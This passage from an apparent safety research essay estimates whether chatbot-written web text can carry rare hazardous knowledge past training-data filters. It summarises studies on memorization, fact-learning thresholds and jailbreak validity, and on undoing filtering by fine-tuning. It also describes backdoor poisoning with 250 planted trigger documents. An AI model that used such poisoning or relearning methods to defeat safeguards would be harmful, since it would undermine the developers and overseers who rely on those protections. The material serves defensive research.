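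However, models can copy a passage that has no exact duplicates in the training data. Barmina and colleagues found copied runs of text that appear only once in the training data in 6.6% of the outputs that one seven-billion-parameter model wrote without a prompt. Such a passage may still have many close variants, such as the same form letter with a different date. All three models were base models, and chat training could raise or lower these rates.

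### Guidelines, papers and protocols

How often models copy technical writing varies a great deal. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, gave models the first 50 tokens of medical documents and looked for copied runs of 50 tokens in their output. The Meditron models are versions of Llama 2 that their developers trained further on the same collections of documents.

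| Model | Clinical guidelines | Research abstracts | Full research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.55% | 0.29% | 0.05% |
| Meditron, 7 billion | 8.85% | 0.33% | 0.11% |
| Meditron, 70 billion | 14.35% | 0.33% | 0.17% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2.22% | 0.24% | not tested |

The largest model copied from guidelines about 84 times as often as from full papers. Much of that difference probably comes from boilerplate. Li and colleagues read 400 of the copied guideline passages, and 192 were the same disclaimer from a medical website. But of all 800 passages they read, including some from abstracts and papers, 118 contained information about drugs, such as instructions for taking them. Models can therefore repeat practical instructions word for word, at least from documents that developers deliberately focused training on.

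The low rates for research papers matter more for hazardous knowledge, because rare experimental details are most likely to appear in papers. Those rates were low even though the test gave the models the opening of each document. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used a task closer to a user's request. GPT models, including GPT-6-sol, received only the title and abstract of published papers and wrote the rest. Outside the abstract, their versions shared almost no 13-grams (runs of 13 words) with the originals, even though some of the originals were probably in the models' training data.

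One of the few exceptions was a table of dataset statistics. Exact numbers from it survived, but many papers had reprinted them.

No published study appears to have measured word-for-word copying of laboratory protocols or equipment manuals. Their copying rates could fall anywhere between the two extremes in the medical results, because a manufacturer's manual may appear on hundreds of websites and a research group's protocol on only one. Researchers could find out by running the same 50-token test on harmless documents and counting how many copies of each exist.

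### Repetition and model size

Text that is repeated in training data is easier to extract from a model, which is the most widely corroborated result in research on memorization, according to *FictionalQA* (2025). This is the main reason to expect models to copy little rare knowledge word for word, since a fact that appears in few documents usually appears in passages with few copies.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested the effect of repetition directly by training models with one billion and eight billion parameters on ordinary web text into which they had inserted chosen passages 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They held back other passages for comparison. They assigned passages to these groups at random, so differences between the groups must come from the number of copies and not from some passages being easier to predict.

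Four copies of a Wikipedia passage in the 100-billion-token training set were enough to make the eight-billion-parameter model predict the text measurably better, but exact copying only began to appear at 16 copies. The larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one. The same number of copies had less effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens, because each copy was a smaller part of the whole. The final model had not memorized passages inserted only during the first quarter of training, but it memorized passages from the last quarter more strongly than passages spread over the whole run.

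Commercial models train on far more text. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Wei and colleagues, which is 150 times the size of their smaller training set. If only the concentration of copies mattered, a passage would need about 2,400 copies in that much text to match the effect of 16 in the smaller set. The two documents containing the village's cooling schedule would be far too few.

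The number of copies a large model needs is almost certainly lower, because larger models memorize text after fewer repetitions. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model memorized up to 50% less code than a larger model trained on the same data. Llama 3.1 70B also memorized far more of the books than Llama 3.1 8B. No published experiment has inserted passages a controlled number of times into the training data of a model as large as the leading chatbots, so nobody outside the companies can say how many copies such a model needs to memorize a passage.

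Counting exact copies can also understate how often a model has seen a passage. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers took 1,000 sequences that a small model could complete word for word and deleted every exact copy from the training data. A new model trained on the remaining text could still complete a significant share of them. Many of the memorized sequences were software licences, which exist in numerous slightly different versions. Cooper and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper on extraction that a model has in effect seen a passage if its training data contained a near-duplicate.

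A detail from one laboratory may therefore appear many times if websites mirror the paper, later authors paste its methods section into their own papers, and a supplier reprints it in a product guide. Such a detail is no longer tail knowledge as defined here. The first premise still largely holds for passages that have only a few versions, but a developer can't judge rarity by counting original sources.

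### Catching the copies

Hazardous machine-written text is also easiest to catch when it copies its source word for word, because it keeps the source's technical terms. If someone posts a chatbot's copy of a paragraph from a scientific paper, the blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used should flag it about as reliably as it flags the paper, provided the paragraph is long enough to include two of those terms.

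Developers could also keep the documents they have removed and search new training data for strings from them. Software for this already exists. Barmina and colleagues built a searchable index of about six trillion tokens, which found the exact text in all 360 test searches for text from the training data. Wei and colleagues used matching on a smaller scale. Before inserting their test passages, they removed 7,540 documents that already contained them from the training set, less than 0.002% of the total, and a manual check found few mistakes.

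Chatbot companies can stop some copied text before anyone posts it. Aerni and colleagues observed that Google's Gemini 1.5 sometimes returned an error when it was reciting existing text, and that OpenAI's models occasionally stopped mid-sentence. Instructions not to copy also helped, cutting the copied share of Llama 3.1's output from around 16% to around 6%. Even with those instructions, models occasionally reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters.

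Duplicate removal protects a filtered model less directly. It reduces memorization in the unfiltered models because they train on each passage fewer times. In the filtered model's training data, however, it normally keeps one copy of each text. If the hazard filter has already removed the original paper, duplicate removal will treat a chatbot's copy of one paragraph as new text. Developers can avoid this by comparing new pages with both the removed and the kept documents.

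A rough calculation suggests that exact copies contribute little. If 1% of the 10,000 chatbot answers in the earlier illustration contained a long copied passage, and one in 20 of those passages included the crucial detail, five answers would contain it. Without a hazard filter, and at the same survival rates as before, those five answers would add an average of 0.2 correct statements to the training data. With a filter, they would add 0.004.

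These defences weaken when the wording changes. A search for 50-token matches will miss a 200-token passage if somebody changes one word in every 20. Models often make such changes themselves. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce 1.42% of a sample of Wikipedia passages exactly, and at least 2.57% when they allowed up to five token edits in the 50-token continuation. The gap between exact and near-exact copying grew with model size. For *The Great Gatsby*, allowing those edits added 76 extractable passages for the smallest Llama 2 model and 1,606 for a model ten times as large.

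Most of the edits the team describes change spacing, punctuation or spelling. These would defeat an exact-string search but leave most technical terms in place for the blocklist to find. Barmina and colleagues also mention search software that tolerates changed, missing or extra words. A chatbot's explanation in everyday language could still escape both the blocklist and this software, but it keeps the rare details only if the model restates them correctly.

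Near-exact copying doesn't guarantee correct details either. A temperature may be only one or two tokens long, so a copy of the cooling schedule could contain a wrong temperature and still fall within the five-edit limit. A model trained on that copy would be trained on a procedure that is correct except for one number.

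## Can a partly false procedure still teach something usable?

A procedure can be almost entirely true and still fail everyone who follows it because one number is wrong. The web probably holds many chatbot answers like this, because a model that cannot produce a rare detail often makes one up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a harmless example in which three popular chatbots answered a question about the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. The paper also shows that the usual training objectives would lead models to write plausible falsehoods even if their training text contained no errors.

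Suppose a chatbot explains the village pottery's green glaze but invents the temperature at which the potter has to slow the cooling. The glaze may fail, or the invented temperature may happen to work or be close enough for the potter to correct with a few test tiles. Even if the glaze fails, the rest of the text may be right about how to mix the glaze, how to fire the bowl and why cooling matters.

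A potter cares whether the glaze works, but for a filtered model, the text surrounding the procedure may matter more. If one paragraph gives a false temperature, the model can still learn what the other paragraphs get right.

### Twenty steps

Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, and a chatbot gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 are right is

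0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each step has a 95% chance of being correct, almost two-thirds of the chatbot's 20-step answers contain at least one error. At 99% per step, 82% of the answers would be free of errors, and at 90% only 12% would. These errors make a reader less likely to find a working procedure. But at 95% per step, the average answer still has 19 correct steps, and a model trained on the answers is exposed to all of them.

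Real errors aren't spread evenly across steps. Suppose 15 of a procedure's 20 steps are textbook groundwork that the chatbot gets right 99.5% of the time, and the other five depend on rare details that it gets right 60% of the time. Only about 7% of the answers are then entirely correct, although the average answer has almost 18 correct steps. Such answers teach the groundwork well but the rare details badly. The groundwork still matters for a filtered model, because the filter removed much of it along with the rare details.

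The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If a chatbot that gets one step wrong is more likely to get the next wrong, the errors are concentrated in fewer answers, and more answers have no errors. In the extreme case, where all the errors fall in the same answers, 95% of the answers would be completely right.

### Fixing a mistake by trial and error

A wrong number gives more protection when other numbers are wrong too. Suppose the glaze works at any temperature within 10 degrees of the ideal one, and the potter can infer from the chatbot's answer only that the ideal lies within a 200-degree range. Ten tiles, fired 20 degrees apart, will cover that range. If two temperatures are wrong and the glaze works only when both are right, the potter may need 100 tiles, and with three wrong temperatures, 1,000.

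The potter can avoid most of that work if each mistake causes a different flaw, such as cracks or a dull colour. Finding three temperatures would then take about 30 tiles. So invented details protect best when several interact and a failed attempt gives no hint about which ones are wrong.

A model that only reads text can't fire a tile to test a procedure, but it can benefit from other people's tests if they post a corrected version. These posts are more worrying than raw chatbot answers because somebody has checked the detail the chatbot was most likely to get wrong.

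### What a working answer has to get right

Researchers who study refusals have a similar problem, because an answer can look dangerous but be useless. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) count a harmful answer as working only if it is relevant to the request, factually correct, in an order that someone could carry out, and complete enough to use. They rechecked samples of answers that four earlier benchmarks had counted as successes. On three of the benchmarks, between 22.1% and 51.0% of these answers failed the new standard.

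Plausible errors are hard to detect, even when a grader checks for them. Wu and colleagues collected 154 answers in which a model had deliberately written something false instead of refusing. Five existing automated grading methods accepted between 57% and 96% of them as real successes. The team's own method, which checks each step with a web search, still accepted 42%. Some of the accepted answers may have been accurate, since the team did not verify that every answer was false. If graders miss this many errors, people who post chatbot answers will miss them too. The software that cleans web text doesn't check facts.

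Wu and colleagues also tested whether graders notice steps in the wrong order, using 137 how-to guides from the website wikiHow. They rearranged each guide so that at least one step came before a step it depended on. Three of the five existing grading methods changed a favourable verdict less than 17% of the time. The new method did so 61% of the time.

Refusal training can also affect accuracy. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that when older models answered despite their refusal training, their answers were sometimes almost as accurate as usual, but in the worst case lost 92% of their accuracy.

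An answer has to meet all four conditions to work for the person who follows it, but a training document doesn't. If a thousand answers each fail for a different reason, none of them works for a reader, but a model trained on all of them could still learn each step from the answers that got it right.

### How accurate models are with ordinary protocols

The 95% per-step figure was invented. Tests on harmless laboratory protocols give a better idea of how often current models go wrong, although none directly measures accuracy per step. Leading models often wrote incomplete or inconsistent protocols, according to *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025).

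Models still struggle with harder versions of the task. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols for their own experiments. It tested nine models with internet access on the same kind of change and graded their answers against a weighted list of what a good answer should contain. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even when only the best of ten attempts counted, the strongest model missed about a quarter of the credit.

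Claude lost credit for omissions as well as false statements, so the lost credit doesn't mean that 40% of what it wrote was wrong. Sivakumar and colleagues also chose difficult tasks and did not measure how well human experts would do on them. They noticed that models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence and worse when a task called for an expert's sense of the best approach, which papers seldom explain.

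In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can repair a faulty protocol. They planted one error in each of 2,000 harmless biology protocols and asked models to name the type of error and correct it. Two language models graded the repairs, giving half marks for a partial fix, and the team scaled the scores to a maximum of 100.

| Planted error | Claude Opus 5 named the type | Claude Opus 5 repair score | GPT-5.6 Sol repair score |
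|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or reagent | 79.4% | 61.2 | 52.6 |
| Two steps that contradict each other | 54.4% | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| Missing step | 78.4% | 38.9 | 39.0 |
| Vague wording instead of an exact instruction | 47.4% | 25.3 | 26.8 |

The bottom two rows support the reassuring argument. Machine-written text often leaves out a step or writes "an appropriate amount" where the original gave a number, and models are worst at repairing these errors. Claude usually recognised that a step was missing but supplied the right one much less often. A filtered model would presumably do worse, since it has read less about the subject.

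In the top row, where the protocol contained a wrong value or the wrong reagent, Claude earned more than 60% of the marks for correcting it. An unfiltered model could therefore correct many of the errors in another model's answer before somebody posts it. The scores may understate how many corrections would work in a laboratory, because graders compared each one with a single reference protocol, and a different amount might have worked as well.

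Planted errors may be easier or harder than real ones, so Li and colleagues also used 259 protocols with mistakes by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 39.5 on these. The same model scored 55.5 in Li and colleagues' system, which runs it in a loop of repairs and checks and gives it notes from earlier corrections.

Finding the error is also hard. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, had models look for wrong steps in 2,649 harmless protocols. GPT-6-luna found 56.6% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 found 55.6%, but both flagged many correct steps. Only 41% of the steps GPT-6-luna flagged were wrong.

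At those rates, GPT-6-luna would have a 57% chance of catching the one wrong step in a 20-step procedure, and it would also flag about 1.6 correct steps. Someone who can't tell the false alarms from the real error may "fix" a step that was right. A small verifier that Shao and colleagues trained for this task did much better. It found 70.3% of the wrong steps, and 85% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Accurate checking therefore seems achievable for anyone who trains a model to do it, and chatbot developers have good reason to do so for ordinary science.

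### Training on deliberately false biology

None of these studies trained a model on faulty text presented as true, but O'Brien and colleagues did. They reasoned that if removing true documents keeps a model ignorant, adding false ones should keep it even more ignorant, but they found otherwise.

The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two falsified versions of 24,453 biology papers, including the sources of the WMDP-Bio questions. In the weakly falsified version, Claude replaced numbers, technical terms and names with wrong ones that would look plausible to a non-expert. In the strongly falsified version, it kept the subject of each paragraph but scrambled the content and added constant references to high-school cell biology. The team then mixed each version into the final phase of training for a model with the strong filter.

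The false papers often raised the models' scores on proxy knowledge instead of lowering them. The paper's appendix plots these scores without giving the numbers, and the team describes only the direction of the changes, not their size. The only benefit was that models trained on the false papers improved slightly more slowly on multiple-choice questions when the team later trained them on the real ones. On the other tests, the false papers added no protection and sometimes reduced it.

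O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to exploit shortcuts in the tests, such as picking the option that sounds most like a right answer. They don't think the models learned true facts from the papers.

Other results from the same paper make this plausible. The model with the strong filter correctly answered 49% of the 405 questions that other models could solve from the options alone, compared with 35% of the remaining questions. The team also trained a model with the weak filter further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after screening them with the blocklist. Its score on the harder questions rose from 33.9% to 35.8%. A small rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned anything hazardous.

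If the shortcut explanation is right, the experiment is not evidence that false procedures teach true ones. But it counts against relying on errors for protection. The team trained the models on thousands of deliberately misleading documents in the final phase of training, yet found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Accidental errors in scattered chatbot answers are unlikely to do better.

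The weakly falsified papers also kept some correct material, because the team had told Claude to leave common knowledge alone and change only material at college level or above. A filtered model could have learned true groundwork from those correct parts, since the filter had removed many of the documents that would normally teach it. This explains less about the strongly falsified papers, where little survived besides some basic vocabulary.

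Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by falsifying some statements in papers on a harmless subject, recording every change, and training a model on the altered papers. They would then test the model separately on the altered and unaltered statements. If it improved only on the unaltered ones, it would have learned from the true parts. If it improved equally on both, shortcuts would be the more likely cause.

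### When errors cancel and when they don't

O'Brien and colleagues offer another reason for the failure. Claude rewrote the papers separately, so the falsehoods probably didn't form a coherent set of beliefs. Claude might have changed a number to 40 in one paper and the same number to 75 in another. Errors that disagree like this tend to cancel out, so the truth has more influence than its share of the documents suggests.

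Suppose nine web pages state whether the village potters cool their kiln slowly or quickly, and each page is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least five of the nine are right is

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.73

where k runs from 5 to 9, and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k pages out of nine. With 99 such pages, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. A language model doesn't count votes, but it does learn to give more probability to the more frequent statement, and decoding settings that favour likely tokens can turn a narrow lead into a firm answer.

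A reader can also find the right answer from sources that are usually wrong, if their errors differ. Suppose each of nine pages gives the right cooling temperature 40% of the time. If all the wrong pages give the same temperature, the right one has a majority 27% of the time. If the wrong pages are instead spread evenly over six wrong temperatures, the right one is the most common 67% of the time.

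Comparing many posts cancels out their errors only if the errors are independent, and chatbots' errors are not. Developers train their models on much the same web pages, so the models pick up the same common mistakes. Models that lack a rare detail also tend to fill in the value that is typical for the subject. Thousands of posts could then give the usual cooling temperature for green glazes instead of the right one, and their errors would not cancel.

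Suppose that for half of all details, every page repeats one chatbot's answer, which is right 60% of the time. For the other half, the pages err independently as before. With nine pages, the majority is right 67% of the time. With a million pages, it is right 80% of the time, and adding more can't raise that figure, because every page repeats the shared errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) confirms that different models tend to make the same mistakes. The overlap was substantially greater among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or basic design. So as chatbots improve, they should make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to cancel by combining answers from different models.

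The effect can be very strong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By a standard formula, n forecasts with equally large errors and a correlation of ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. At a correlation of 0.77, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 1.3. An unlimited number of people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth five.

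Results about forecasts may not apply to facts about glazes, and some pairs of models have much less in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined cases where at least one of two models got a difficult science question wrong, and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. For four example pairs, the share ranged from 2% to 47%. Errors would therefore cancel out more on a web full of answers from very different models than on one dominated by a few similar chatbots.

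Shared errors help protect a filtered model as long as popular chatbots get the rare detail wrong, but this protection can fade quickly. If the next version of a popular chatbot gets the detail right, its users' new posts will all tend to be right too.

Models may also slightly prefer correct answers even when wrong ones are equally common in their training text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on text that contained each problem twice, once with the correct answer and once with a random error. A model that reproduced these frequencies would score 50% on the paper's measure of preference for the correct answer. The 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0%, while models with 3.5 million to 26 million parameters did no better than chance.

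A likely reason, as the title suggests, is that many correct answers follow from one rule, which is easier to learn than a long list of unrelated mistakes. The village's cooling temperature doesn't follow from such a rule, so a model would probably learn it only if the pages that state it correctly outnumber those that get it wrong.

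## How many correct mentions does a filtered model need?

Even when correct pages outnumber wrong ones, there may be too few for a filtered model to learn from. A model might learn the village's cooling temperature from ten correct mentions scattered over trillions of words, or it might not. How well machine-written text passes on rare knowledge therefore depends on how many mentions a model needs. The clearest evidence comes from invented facts, because researchers can control exactly how often those facts appear in the training data.

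### Invented people in ordinary web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented many people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They wrote these details into short biographies, varying the wording and sentence order each time, and mixed the biographies with educational web pages. After training a model on the mixture, they gave it the start of a sentence about one of these details, such as a person's birth city, and counted only exact answers as correct.

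One model had 410 million parameters and trained on 32 billion tokens, with 1.28 million people in the mixture. When biographies made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the text, the model did no better than random guessing. At 40%, its accuracy jumped to 80%. A 70-million-parameter model, with 320,000 people in its mixture, changed less abruptly:

| Biographies' share of the text | Accuracy of the 70-million-parameter model |
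|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

To test whether models below the threshold just needed more training, Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20% and trained the small model on 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy stayed near zero. The larger model also learned almost nothing after about 200 exposures to each biography. As the share fell, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially.

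So even many exposures can fail if they are spread too thinly. This supports the reassuring view, since no hazardous subject makes up anything close to 20% of a web crawl. But the relevant figure for a hazardous detail is how often that detail appears, and a single fact doesn't need 40% of the training text to itself. That share covered 320,000 people, each of whom appeared only about once in every 80 million tokens of the small model's training text.

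### Why a model ignores facts it has room for

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack with a weight limit, who takes whatever is most useful per kilogram. The model can store a limited number of bits, and training pushes it to use them where they most reduce prediction error across all the text. Improving its grammar helps in almost every sentence, but storing one person's birthplace helps only when that person comes up. The model can therefore fail to learn the biographies even if it has enough capacity for all of them.

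As models grow, they learn the most valuable common patterns in web text first, so each further bit of capacity used on web text brings a smaller gain. Eventually, using that bit to store a biography brings a larger gain. Since all the biographies are equally frequent, they become worth storing at about the same model size, which explains the jump.

This reasoning also predicts how the threshold depends on size. Suppose the model's error on web text falls with its capacity M as M^(−α). The gain from one more unit of capacity is then proportional to M^(−α−1), and a fact is worth storing only if its frequency in the training text exceeds

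f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues estimated from the error on web text that α + 1 should be about 1.28. When they measured the threshold directly, they got 1.15. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. They found a similar trend in published models, including the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families: larger models could reliably answer questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects. That test used page views as a proxy for frequency, and the slope varied between families.

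Near the threshold, small changes in frequency have large effects. With biographies at 20% of the text, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about the 1.28 million people. Gu and colleagues then discarded some of the people at random and repeated the rest more often. The model answered 39.8% of the questions about the original set with 720,000 people left, but 1.2% with 800,000 left.

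Chatbots tend to repeat the same few claims, which could have a similar effect on the web, lifting those claims above the threshold and leaving the others below it. This favours the reassuring view if the repeated claims are general statements, as Wright and colleagues' examples were, but not if many people ask for the same detail.

Short restatements can also bring facts above the threshold. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues took real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people and added one-line summaries giving each person's name, birth date and occupation. This roughly tripled the frequency of each fact, which allowed the model to learn 20 times as many facts. The summaries helped because they fit more mentions into the same amount of text, much as a chatbot does when it condenses a long paper into a few lines.

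### What the threshold means for larger models

The measured exponent allows a rough calculation for models closer in size to current chatbots. The table starts from the frequency at which the 70-million-parameter model reached 40% accuracy and assumes 15 trillion tokens of training text, the amount used for Llama 3.

| Parameters | One exposure needed in every | Exposures needed in 15 trillion tokens |
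|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 80 million tokens | 190,000 |
| 8 billion | 19 billion tokens | 800 |
| 100 billion | 350 billion tokens | 40 |
| 1 trillion | 5 trillion tokens | 3 |

Only the frequency in the first row comes from an experiment. The largest model that Gu and colleagues trained had 6.9 billion parameters, so the last two rows are a long extrapolation. With an exponent of 1.0 instead of 1.15, a 100-billion-parameter model would need about 130 exposures instead of 40. The theory also assumes that a model has trained long enough to learn everything worth storing, and three exposures may be too few for that, however large the model is.

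The experiment by Wei and colleagues partly tests the second row. They inserted invented biographies into 100 billion tokens of text, where the calculation implies that an eight-billion-parameter model should need about five exposures. With 16 copies of a biography, their model of that size recovered missing details with close to 100% accuracy if the prompt contained most of the biography. Accuracy was much lower if the prompt gave only the person's name, which is closer to Gu and colleagues' test. Wei and colleagues' model was also over a hundred times larger than Gu and colleagues', so the results of 16 copies and 3,000 exposures are less contradictory than they appear.

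The threshold is less strict for some facts. Wei and colleagues also inserted trivia questions with their answers, and accuracy on those questions rose after a single insertion. BLOOM also seems to have learned some facts from only a few documents.

The wording of the mentions matters too. When Wei and colleagues inserted paraphrases of exam questions, the model still failed the original questions. But with biographies, many different paraphrases worked better than many identical copies when the prompt gave only a name. Chatbots usually rephrase what they have learned, so a model may learn a frequently mentioned fact better from their answers than from copies of one page.

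### Earlier work on exposures

Gu and colleagues built on an experiment in *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models only on invented biographies. The models stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact, and reached the 2 bits mentioned earlier only after 1,000. These figures describe how much a model stores when facts compete for all its capacity, so they don't mean that any single fact needs 1,000 exposures.

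Allen-Zhu and Li also diluted the biographies with seven times as much junk text, which hurt rare facts most. The models' capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20, compared with 1.3 for facts with 1,000 exposures. When the researchers put a special token before every useful passage, much as a website's name might appear at the top of a page, the 20-fold loss shrank to twofold because the models learned to prioritize the marked text. If web text carries similar labels, a detail on a chatty forum may be harder to learn than the same detail in an encyclopedia.

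Learning can also be gradual from the start. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted 2,048 invented facts, such as that a certain company sells silver-plated bicycles, into the training text of small models. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. But these facts were very frequent by web standards. Even the lowest dose in the main experiments, 20 exposures in roughly seven billion tokens, is equivalent to about 40,000 in 15 trillion.

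Their main result is about transfer between languages, which matters here because hazard filters such as O'Brien and colleagues' cover mostly English. When a model with 360 million parameters, trained on English and Arabic, was asked a question in one language, an exposure in the other language helped only 0.9% as much as an exposure in the same language. At seven billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. A hundred Arabic pages that get past an English filter would therefore help the larger model's English answers about as much as six English pages. But a user could ask the question in Arabic, and then all hundred pages would count in full.

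### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether a filtered model can learn the missing subject when someone deliberately teaches it. They fine-tuned their filtered models on the genuine versions of the 24,453 biology papers that Claude had falsified in their other experiment. The models went through the papers twice, for 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps, which took 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models resisted this training better than models with any other safeguard in all but one of the team's tests.

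If fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the subject can't restore the knowledge, a few stray pages in the pretraining data may seem harmless. Fine-tuning is in most ways the harder test of filtering. It presents the subject without interruption, while stray pages may be separated by hundreds of billions of tokens on other subjects. It also comes last, so no later text can overwrite what the model has learned. Wei and colleagues inserted some passages only early in training, and later text did overwrite what the model had learned from them.

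In other ways, scattered pages have the advantage over fine-tuning. The model trains on them while it is still building its general knowledge, whereas fine-tuning makes small adjustments to a finished model. A filtered model also starts fine-tuning with little related knowledge to connect new facts to. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that further training taught models almost nothing lasting about people and places that had rarely appeared in their earlier training.

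The models also saw individual facts less often than the token count suggests. A detail found in only one of the papers appeared only twice in the 305 million tokens. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filtered models resist a broad attempt to teach them a subject, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a few hundred correct mentions of one temperature.

A newer experiment suggests that filtering is much easier to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to about one billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on PubMed, a collection of medical papers. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

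But a model can get much better at predicting medical text by picking up the vocabulary and style of the papers, without learning the facts in them. In one test from *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, a one-billion-parameter model trained on the same documents a hundred times. Its predictions of the text improved and then levelled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five rounds and then collapsed. Glarou and Jaggi's result probably means that a filtered model can recover the general language of a subject quickly, while the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that precise facts take much longer.

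Developers may be able to make relearning harder. At regular intervals during pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Their largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. They did not test whether this also slows learning from scattered pages.

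### A planted trigger is easier to learn than a fact

People who worry about small numbers of documents can cite a result on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training text to change a model's behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, taught models to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. In models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 planted documents were enough, though 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

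A model may need more than 250 correct mentions to learn a fact, because the planted documents taught something easier. They all contained the same unusual phrase, which appeared nowhere else, so no other text taught the model a different response to it. A question about the village's glaze can be worded in many ways, and the web contains many temperatures for other glazes, which the model could give instead. The planted response was also very easy to learn because any gibberish would do, whereas only one temperature is right. Each planted document contained at least 400 tokens of gibberish, so the set gave the model at least 100,000 tokens to learn from, compared with about 250 to 500 tokens from the same number of mentions of a temperature.

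More complex behaviours seem to need more text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a trigger for one such behaviour worked on at most 1.4% of prompts when planted text made up 0.01% or less of the training data.

Part of the poisoning result may still apply to facts. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. Doubling the ordinary text for their smaller models made little difference. But Wei and colleagues found that their models memorized facts and passages less well when the training set was larger. The results may differ because nothing in the ordinary text competes with a trigger. If some facts behave more like triggers, training on more ordinary text won't keep a model from learning them.

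*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites the poisoning result as a reason to think that larger models need more accurate filters, because each missed document still has an effect even as the total amount of text grows. Rathi and Radford, however, found that filtering becomes more effective with more training compute. Both claims can be true because Rathi and Radford compared filtered models with unfiltered ones, and the gap between them can widen even while the filtered models slowly learn more.

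### How much new web text is machine-written?

The number of exposures depends partly on how much machine-written text the web contains. The Pew estimate of over a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release covers only pages with a publication date, which are 10% to 15% of the total. But a separate study of newly published websites, which Bestvater and colleagues cite, found a similar share, 35%.

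The machine-written share is higher for articles. The firm Graphite checked 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that about half of new ones have been mainly machine-written since early 2025. A fair current estimate for new English pages is therefore between a third and a half, depending on what one counts.

For a training set, the absolute number of machine-written pages matters more. Common Crawl adds three to five billion pages a month, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). About 28% of its text is English, judging by the language filter that Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto applied to an older version of the archive in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). If one in ten of the English pages is machine-written, as in the sample that Bestvater and colleagues checked, the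 archive gains roughly 80 to 140 million machine-written English pages a month, or a billion in about seven to twelve months.

### An estimate of the exposures

Suppose, then, that a developer collects a billion machine-written pages, and that one hazardous detail matters. The other values in this table are illustrative.

| Input | Value | Pages left | Evidence for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written pages | 1 billion | 1,000,000,000 | Fairly good |
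| Pages on the subject | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | None |
| Pages that state the detail | 10% | 1,000 | None |
| Pages that state it correctly | 40% | 400 | Only for harmless facts |
| Pages the hazard filter misses | 5% | 20 | 2% for scientific papers, unknown for chatbot answers |

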